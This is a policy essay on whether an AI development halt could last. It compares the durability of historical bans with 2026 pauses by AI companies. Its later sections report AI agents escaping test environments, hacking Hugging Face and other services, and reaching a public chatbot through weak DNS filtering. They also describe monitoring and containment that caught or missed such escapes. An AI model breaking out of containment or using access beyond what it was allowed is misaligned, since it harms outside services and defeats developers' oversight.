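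The cloning taboo also had the advantage of forming early. Politicians condemned human cloning within weeks of the news about Dolly, before anybody had built a company around it. A taboo on advanced AI would have to drive away investors who had already committed money and researchers who were proud of their work. Barnett thought it would be harder to create than the cloning taboo, because AI is only software and runs on the same chips as video games. Others in the debate replied that a ban would at first need to cover only very large collections of chips, and that people might feel more disgust once robots could take their jobs. That disgust might produce a taboo, but because it would be based on jobs, it could persist after the danger of losing control of AI had passed, as Barnett feared.

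The cloning ban is also easier to maintain because it forbids one act that everyone involved can recognise, putting a cloned embryo in a womb. Building superintelligence has no such clear starting point, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP looks much like one half the size. People might come to see building superintelligence as shameful long before they felt anything about large training runs, and companies could then get very close to superintelligence without breaking the taboo.

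## How other long-lasting bans fared when breaking them became more rewarding

Cloning a person was never worth much to anyone, so the cloning ban hasn't faced the pressure that a halt on AI would. Some other bans did become more rewarding to break. Scientists learned to grow human embryos almost up to a legal limit that had once been far out of reach, and oil prices nearly doubled while Congress was banning drilling off most of the American coast. Whaling, by contrast, became less profitable during its ban, and nobody has ever made money from mining in Antarctica.

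### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Since 1990, British law has forbidden researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit proposed in 1984 by a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains why the limit is 14 days: at about two weeks, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo begins to form the layers that will become its organs. By then it can also no longer split into twins. Many other countries copied the limit into their laws or research guidelines.

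For its first quarter-century, nobody could have broken the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab. Embryos in a dish died after little more than a week because they needed to attach to a womb by then. In 2016 two teams got embryos to attach to the dish instead, kept them alive for 12 or 13 days, and stopped only because of the rule. Longer experiments might now reveal why some pregnancies fail and how birth defects begin, so the researchers had a reason to want a later limit.

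In May 2021, five years after the breakthrough, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, dropped the 14-day limit from its guidelines and left reviewers to judge longer experiments case by case, according to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*. It needed nobody else's consent to do so. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that the task force that wrote the new guidelines included some of the scientists responsible for the 2016 breakthrough. A critique from the Royal Society of Canada objects that the stem cell society acted before any public debate, which might have endorsed the old limit, and warns that countries without their own rules could become havens for this research.

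Britain's limit on human embryo research is still 14 days because only Parliament can change it. The HFEA, the country's fertility regulator, has recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway. *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, 2025) calls the limit "remarkable in standing the test of time", but for most of that time laboratories could not keep embryos alive long enough to break it.

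Parliament may simply act more slowly than a professional society. If it does accept 28 days, it will loosen the limit by one step but keep the principle that there should be a limit.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Most countries forbid using it to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

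Fortune's *Gene editing* records that a group of scientists called for an international moratorium in March 2019. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never agreed to this, but as far as anyone knows, no other scientist has repeated He's experiment. The norm therefore survived a serious violation, but others had little reason to copy the experiment, because the twins could have been protected from HIV in simpler ways.

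The reward has since grown. Gene editing has become more precise, doctors already use it to treat sickle cell disease, and investors are now interested in embryos. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, was raising money to work on embryo editing. That October another company, Preventive, whose backers include OpenAI head Sam Altman, announced that it had raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Business Standard (2025) reports that Preventive is looking at other countries because of the American ban, but has promised not to begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes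 a third company, Origin Genomics in New York, which is testing its method on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. They are doing research that the law allows and preparing for it to allow more, much as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict of firms that doubt a ban will last.

The American ban on gene-edited babies would be easy to end, because it lapses unless Congress renews it every year. It is a clause in a yearly spending bill, first added in 2015, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to create such a baby. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Public opinion may not protect the ban for long either. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to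 treat a serious disease present at birth, though only 19% approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent.

### Whaling and the review that never ended

The ban on commercial whaling began as a pause. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Whalers had killed about 80,000 whales a year at the industry's peak in the 1960s, according to Our World in Data, and scientists could no longer agree on how many it was safe to catch. Under the decision (reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010), the IWC was to keep the limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess their effects and consider setting new ones.

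The text set no criteria for reopening a hunt. It also made reopening difficult, because the zero limit stays in place unless three quarters of the members voting agree to change it.

The scientists did much of what the decision asked of them. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, they spent more than eight years on a formula for setting safe catches of plentiful species, designed to work even with poor data. When governments put off adopting it in 1993, the chairman of the IWC's scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The IWC accepted the formula the following year but refused to use it until members also agreed on an inspection system.

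Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) never agreed on the rules for resuming commercial whaling. They argued over observers on ships, DNA records of whale meat and who would pay. In 2004 the IWC's chairman proposed a package that would have allowed whaling in national waters for an initial period of about five years. Some governments objected to any link between agreeing the rules and lifting the ban. In effect, they would discuss conditions for whaling but wouldn't promise to allow it once whalers met them. By then many members opposed all commercial whaling, however plentiful the whales. A Japanese proposal to lift the ban lost by 29 votes to 23 in 2005, and the talks reached an impasse the following year.

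Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the ban on commercial whaling. A member of the International Whaling Commission that objects to a new limit in time isn't bound by it, and SeafoodSource's *Japanese commercial whaling to resume in July* lists Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union as having objected to the ban. Japan dropped its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then used a clause in the 1946 whaling convention that lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research. Japan set the number of permits itself and sold the meat.

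The catch figures in this table come from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. They exclude subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. From 1989 on, each year's figure includes the Antarctic season that began that year.

| Year | Commercial catch | Catch under research permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, with the 1985/86 Antarctic season | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1989 | 0 | 415 | 415 |
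| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 999 | 0 | 999 |

The total whale catch fell by 93% in the first few years of the whaling ban, then more than quadrupled by 2005, although the ban's wording hadn't changed. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its formal objection to the ban. Iceland had left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, then rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it hunt. Japan's research catch had grown from 273 whales in the 1987/88 season to 1,243. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic permits weren't for the purposes of scientific research. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic for one season, then returned with a redesigned programme.

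Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, after members had voted down another proposal to reopen commercial whaling. In a statement quoted by Alabama Public Radio, its government complained that other members cared "exclusively" about protecting whales and ignored evidence that some species were abundant. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reports the first commercial landing that July.

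Japan's catch fell after it left the International Whaling Commission, from 640 whales in 2018 to 270 in 2022, partly because it stopped hunting in the Antarctic. It had little reason to hunt more, because the Japanese were eating only a few thousand tonnes of whale meat a year by the time it left, down from more than 200,000 tonnes in 1962. Iceland may stop whaling altogether. Williams (2026), in *Iceland towards ban on whaling*, reports that its government will introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, little more than two years after an interim government issued five-year licences.

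The ban on commercial whaling has outlasted every attempt to lift it. The latest was a resolution proposed by Antigua and Barbuda with four co-sponsors. Grenada, which wasn't one of them, withdrew it on the last day of an International Whaling Commission meeting in October 2026, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). Members had agreed to review the pause within eight years, but it has lasted forty. Scientists produced a method for restarting safely, but many of the governments that had to approve it no longer wanted to restart. This is the nearest real example of what Barnett fears about AI.

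### Drilling off the American coast

Congress used the opposite default rule for offshore oil, where a ban on new drilling lapsed unless Congress renewed it each year. From 1982, its annual spending bills forbade the Interior Department to spend money on leasing selected waters. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty 2010) shows that the ban changed from year to year. It covered about 35 million acres in 1983 and 84 million in 1990. By 1990 it protected waters off the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and parts of Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico, and President George H. W. Bush added a separate executive ban that year.

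Coastal states wanted to protect their beaches, fishing and tourism from oil spills. Oil companies stood to gain from drilling, as did states that hoped for jobs and revenue. In 2003 Congress lifted the offshore drilling ban in one area off Alaska at the request of the state's delegation. In 2007 the government's leasing agency planned a lease sale off Virginia, although the ban still covered those waters.

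Congress renewed the ban 26 times. Then the average price of regular petrol rose from $3.11 a gallon in early January 2008 to $4.11 in early July, when crude oil reached a record of about $147 a barrel. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who put new energy production ahead of conservation rose from 35% in February to 47% in June. In a Gallup poll that May, 57% favoured drilling in coastal and wilderness areas that were then off limits.

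President George W. Bush had said he would keep the executive ban until Congress dropped its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* records that he changed his mind and lifted it on 14 July. Democratic leaders in Congress still opposed unrestricted drilling. But to keep the congressional ban, they would have had to put it in a spending bill that Bush might veto, a few weeks before a national election. They left it out, and the ban lapsed on 30 September.

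The ban's opponents might well have failed if they had needed to repeal it. In May 2008, when petrol was already expensive, the Senate voted 56 to 42 against a Republican energy plan that would have opened some of these waters. Opinion shifted further that summer, but winning another eighteen senators to reach the sixty votes usually needed would have been difficult.

The price rise didn't last. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* notes that oil had fallen below $40 a barrel by the end of the year. When Congress passed another spending bill in March 2009, under a new Democratic president, it didn't restore the ban. A few months of high prices had ended a 26-year-old policy, and its supporters now needed a new law to restore it.

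Even so, companies did not rush to drill. Government leasing plans take years to prepare, and in April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf. The government sold no new leases off the Atlantic or Pacific coast in the following decade. If a halt on AI lapsed, companies would face less delay, because they could start a training run as soon as they had the chips and staff.

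One part of the offshore ban survived 2008. Congress had closed most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico until June 2022 under a separate 2006 law. Oil there had become just as valuable as elsewhere offshore, but nobody had to vote to keep the ban, and it ran its full term. In 2020, President Trump ordered a further ten years of protection.

### Mining in Antarctica

In 1988, after six years of talks, governments agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict controls. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and governments negotiated a ban instead. The Madrid Protocol of 1991, in force since 1998, forbids all mining there and all prospecting other than scientific research.

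People often say that this ban expires in 2048, but it has no end date. Until 2048, the states with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can lift it only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them may call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would then take several steps:

- A majority of the protocol's members would have to vote for the change, including three quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991.
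- Three quarters of the states with voting rights would have to ratify it, including every one of those 26.
- Binding rules on how to mine would have to be in force.

The United States refused to sign until the other governments added a withdrawal clause. Under that clause, if members approve a change but too few ratify it within three years, any state may give notice and leave two years later. This fits Koremenos's argument that governments accept stricter obligations when they know how they could escape them.

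The ban on mining in Antarctica has held, but it has been easy to keep. Ice about two kilometres thick covers nearly all of the continent, and nobody has found a deposit worth the cost of reaching it. Russia has surveyed the surrounding sea bed for oil and gas, but maintains that this is scientific work. If drilling there became profitable, the requirement to agree on mining rules before lifting the ban might matter as much as the voting procedure. Whaling countries faced a similar condition, which let opponents of whaling keep that ban in place by never agreeing to an inspection system.

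### Which bans survived a rising reward

| Ban | Exit terms | If nobody acts | Reward for breaking it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit in professional guidelines | None | Continues | Rose after 2016 | Dropped in 2021 |
| 14-day limit in British law (1990) | None | Continues | Rose after 2016 | Still in force |
| Gene-edited babies, US spending clause (2015) | Yearly renewal | Lapses | Rising | Renewed so far |
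| Commercial whaling (1982) | Scientific review by 1990, but no test | Continues | Fell | Still in force, but widely evaded |
| US offshore drilling (1982) | Yearly renewal | Lapses | Rose sharply in 2008 | Lapsed in 2008 |
| Drilling in the eastern Gulf (2006) | End date in 2022 | Continues until 2022 | Rose sharply in 2008 | Lasted its full term |
| Antarctic mining (1991) | Review possible from 2048, but no test | Continues | Almost none so far | Still in force |

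Rising rewards help explain when a ban comes under attack. Both bans that ended did so soon after the forbidden activity became more valuable. But British embryo law and the ban in the eastern Gulf held despite the same rise in value.

The offshore drilling comparison suggests that it matters whether a ban continues or lapses by default. In 2008, the same Congress faced the same oil price in the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf, but only the Atlantic ban, which needed renewing, ended. The comparison is imperfect because the 2006 law protecting the eastern Gulf was part of a bargain that opened other parts of the Gulf, and Florida politicians from both parties defended it. A ban that needs renewing can also last for decades if few people oppose it, as the Atlantic ban did before 2008.

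The default rule can't explain the difference between the two embryo limits, since both continue until somebody changes them. They differ in who has to agree to a change. A professional society could rewrite its own guidelines with the help of scientists who wanted to do the research, whereas British researchers have to persuade Parliament. Tsebelis's theory of veto players covers both comparisons, because a ban is safer when ending it requires the consent of several bodies that don't stand to gain from ending it. The default rule matters because it determines whether supporters need consent to renew the ban or opponents need consent to end it.

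The effect of missing exit criteria is harder to judge, because none of these bans had a real test for lifting it. The whaling ban has lasted without one. The lack of a test may even have helped, since opponents of whaling never had to admit that whalers had met the conditions. But it also gave Iceland and Japan a grievance and a reason to leave the International Whaling Commission.

Seven bans are too few to support a firm conclusion, and because they are among the best known, they probably make bans look more durable than they are. Others failed early and left less of a record. In 1899, for example, several great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft had become much more promising weapons, and France, Germany and Russia were among the countries that declined to sign.

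None of these bans covered anything like superintelligence, either. Killing a few hundred whales under a doubtful permit did little damage to a ban that was saving thousands. An oil company that drilled early could not have used the oil to take control of its rivals.

Of these bans, the whaling moratorium is legally the closest to MIRI's draft, because it has no end date and only a large majority can lift it. But unlike whaling, which became less rewarding over time, forbidden AI development would probably become more rewarding. A halt might therefore stay in force on paper while governments looked for exceptions, perhaps by presenting the training of powerful models as safety research. The draft would make this harder than it was for Japan, which issued its own whaling permits, because the United States and China could each veto an exception that the other wanted. If both wanted to resume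 development, however, they could approve each other's exceptions.

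## How AI companies' own pauses and slowdowns have held

None of the leading AI laboratories adopted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter called for. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, founded his own AI company that year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because companies would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so Amodei compares working on their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work.

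### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four services OpenAI hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

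OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest run stayed on hold until OpenAI had more evidence that its models were aligned. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI spent the time isolating its research systems from the internet and extending its automatic monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

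Astra went on sale within five weeks of the warning about its hacking abilities. By 11 September, so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its service for developers running as normal. It decided not to restart the run in which the agent escaped.

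OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access.

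The second escape raises doubts about how OpenAI decided to resume training after the first. In August the company had described new controls designed to prevent a single compromised program from giving a model access to the internet. A month later an agent found a way out. The new monitoring caught it well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the company had apparently restarted training before it had found all the gaps in its containment.

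On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were not yet a pass-or-fail test.

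### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic had no such emergency when it delayed its next model. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens.

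Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining changed. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which should make faking a pause harder.

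Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to restrain recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

| Episode | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for restarting | Length | What ended it |
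|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August 2026 | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the newest models | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Eleven days | OpenAI's decision |
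| Anthropic, from November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of a new model to improve later ones | None | 14 days for each model | The date |

Only the waiting period has a fixed end. In the other cases, the company that stopped work decides when it has done enough to restart.

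### How much time these measures buy

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks its model slightly underestimates the latter delay. Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, so the company can presumably start the postponed run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

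The waiting periods have a larger effect. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are very uncertain.

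They are also much smaller than what Amodei says he wants. In his September essay, he thought that companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models became critically capable and spent it on alignment. Lifland estimates that even the longest waiting period Amodei proposes would provide less than half a year. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

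### What company leaders asked for, and what they did

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere, but did not ask their employers to slow down. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should not wait for the government before they start designing ways to coordinate.

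The heads of the largest laboratories went further on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay that morning, calling for companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He warned that more capable agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed his position within nine hours.

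These were calls for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his November essay still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know they had only wanted regulation that favoured them. Musk's and Hassabis's brief endorsements on 12 September didn't commit their companies to anything specific. OpenAI and Anthropic did act, although an escaped agent did more to prompt OpenAI's September pause than Amodei's essay did. The day before the essay appeared, reports emerged that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

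No joint pause followed. OpenAI has since promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". It has also proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass it. MIRI's draft has the same gap, although a test of monitoring would be much easier to define than a test of whether superintelligence is safe.

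### Written promises that depend on rivals

Several companies had already written down when they would hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI needs safeguards even to continue developing it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

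The same revision allowed OpenAI to loosen these rules if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind similarly said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other developers did too.

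Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it weakened this to a promise to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

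Under clauses like these, as in the repeated game, each company restrains itself only while the others do. The clauses protect a careful company from falling behind because of its own promises. But one reckless developer could give all the others grounds to relax their rules, and each company judges for itself whether that has happened.

So far, written rules have been a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI's framework did slow Astra in August, as written, but Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework because models are approaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company says it is strengthening its safeguards, and the new version may well be stricter, but the rewrite shows that a company can change the conditions for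 a pause just as they start to apply.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That quarter included the launch of Astra and nearly all of the September pause. OpenAI kept making money during the pause because its customers could still use the models it had already released.

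But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, so it still depends on investors, who presumably invest for the much larger profits that better models might bring. A long halt would save the company a great deal on training and could improve its accounts at first, but it would remove the main reason to invest. OpenAI could probably survive a pause of a few weeks every quarter much more easily than a halt with no end date.

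Anthropic depends on investors too. Its initial public offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later it announced the delay to its next model, and its shares opened about 7% higher. Investors may have thought that a short delay would make an accident or a harsh new law less likely. They may also have agreed with Lifland that six weeks hardly mattered, or been reacting to other news. In any of these cases, the rise is little evidence of how they would treat a delay of several years.

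Altman chose not to take OpenAI public in 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better under private ownership. AI companies face pressure from protesters as well as shareholders. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it disadvantages the company in the near term.

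### Should one company pause alone?

In the autumn of 2026, people who worried about AI argued over whether a company should stop even if its rivals kept going. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the AI industry, attacked a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause and differs less from his critics in practice than it looks. Alexander would most like everyone, including governments, to agree to a pause. His second choice is a pause agreed among the companies that care most about alignment, as he restates in a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

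If both fail, Alexander wants to keep the option of having the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before releasing it. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the plan of people who simply want their own side to win, since both groups would build dangerous AI faster in the belief that they are the good guys.

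Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander rejects only the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving proposes a better one, in which a company would stop training frontier models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its example failed to persuade others to pause. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

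A reader's comment on Anthropic's delay includes numbers that help show why the right to resume matters. Suppose the future has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, 60% if a rival does, and, purely for illustration, 90% if everyone pauses. A company should then stop for good only if it thinks the others are at least 67% likely to follow. If it could resume, and the lost time reduced the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78%, a 17% likelihood that the others would follow would be enough. If the lost time reduced the chance to 70%, that likelihood would have to be at least 50%.

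Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly a pausing company loses its lead and how likely others are to copy the pause. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that rivals pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other. His own plan has a similar difficulty, since a company would have to decide when its example had failed, and commercial pressure might lead it to decide that early.

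OpenAI's pauses don't test this plan, because rivals had little chance to join them. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning afterward, and disclosed its September pause only six days before it ended. Anthropic's delay comes closer to a test, because Amodei announced it when it had weeks left and called for limits on the whole industry. But he did not make resuming depend on what other companies did.

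### From weeks to decades

These episodes are evidence that AI companies will stop expensive work without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that the companies would tolerate a halt lasting decades, partly because the companies chose when to stop and what to keep running. OpenAI had specific faults to fix and could resume once it believed it had fixed them. An open-ended halt would last until researchers solved alignment, and nobody knows how long that would take.

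The pauses were also too short for a rival to gain much from them. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, who would overtake them if they slowed down by more than that lead. On that reasoning, even if every American company joined a slowdown, they could give up no more than about a year of progress without being overtaken, unless China slowed down too.

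None of the company pauses that have ended seems to have lasted too long, and OpenAI's first was, if anything, too short. But Barnett's fear is about governments and voters, who wouldn't lose revenue each week a ban stayed in place. A company that can lift its own pause has a strong reason to do so, whereas members of MIRI's Executive Council could each have reasons to refuse to lift a halt.

Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test of voluntary restraint if its safeguards aren't ready by then. With shareholders watching, it would have to choose between sticking to its own condition for restarting and protecting its competitive position, and each further postponement would make that choice harder.

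## How government limits on AI have fared under lobbying and changes of office

OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms of their own pauses and decided when to end them. A halt would depend on governments, which have been limiting AI in small ways since 2022 and have already weakened several of those limits. These limits have faced some of the pressures a halt would face, including a change of president and companies that were losing valuable sales. However, none of them was a worldwide ban or was motivated mainly by fear of human extinction.

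### An order that ended with its president's term

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its strictest provision required developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and to share the results of their safety tests. It didn't stop anyone from training or selling a model. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

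Complying with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI meant paperwork for a handful of companies, so the burden of compliance can't explain why the order ended so quickly. Trump had campaigned against it and could revoke it without Congress. A halt that rested on an executive order might also last only until the other party won the presidency.

The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that American governments tend to replace organisations instead of closing them. The new president had dropped the rule he inherited, but within nineteen months his administration introduced something similar but weaker. In early August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, it set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, according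 to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, though the details remained unclear.

### Chip sales to China

In October 2022, the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, mainly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that the rules still allowed, and a year later the administration banned those too. Nvidia then made an even weaker chip for China, the H20. The administration had tightened the limit even though it was costing one of America's most valuable companies sales in a very large market.

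Biden's last rule on chips, issued in January 2025, would have capped exports to most countries from 15 May. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule.

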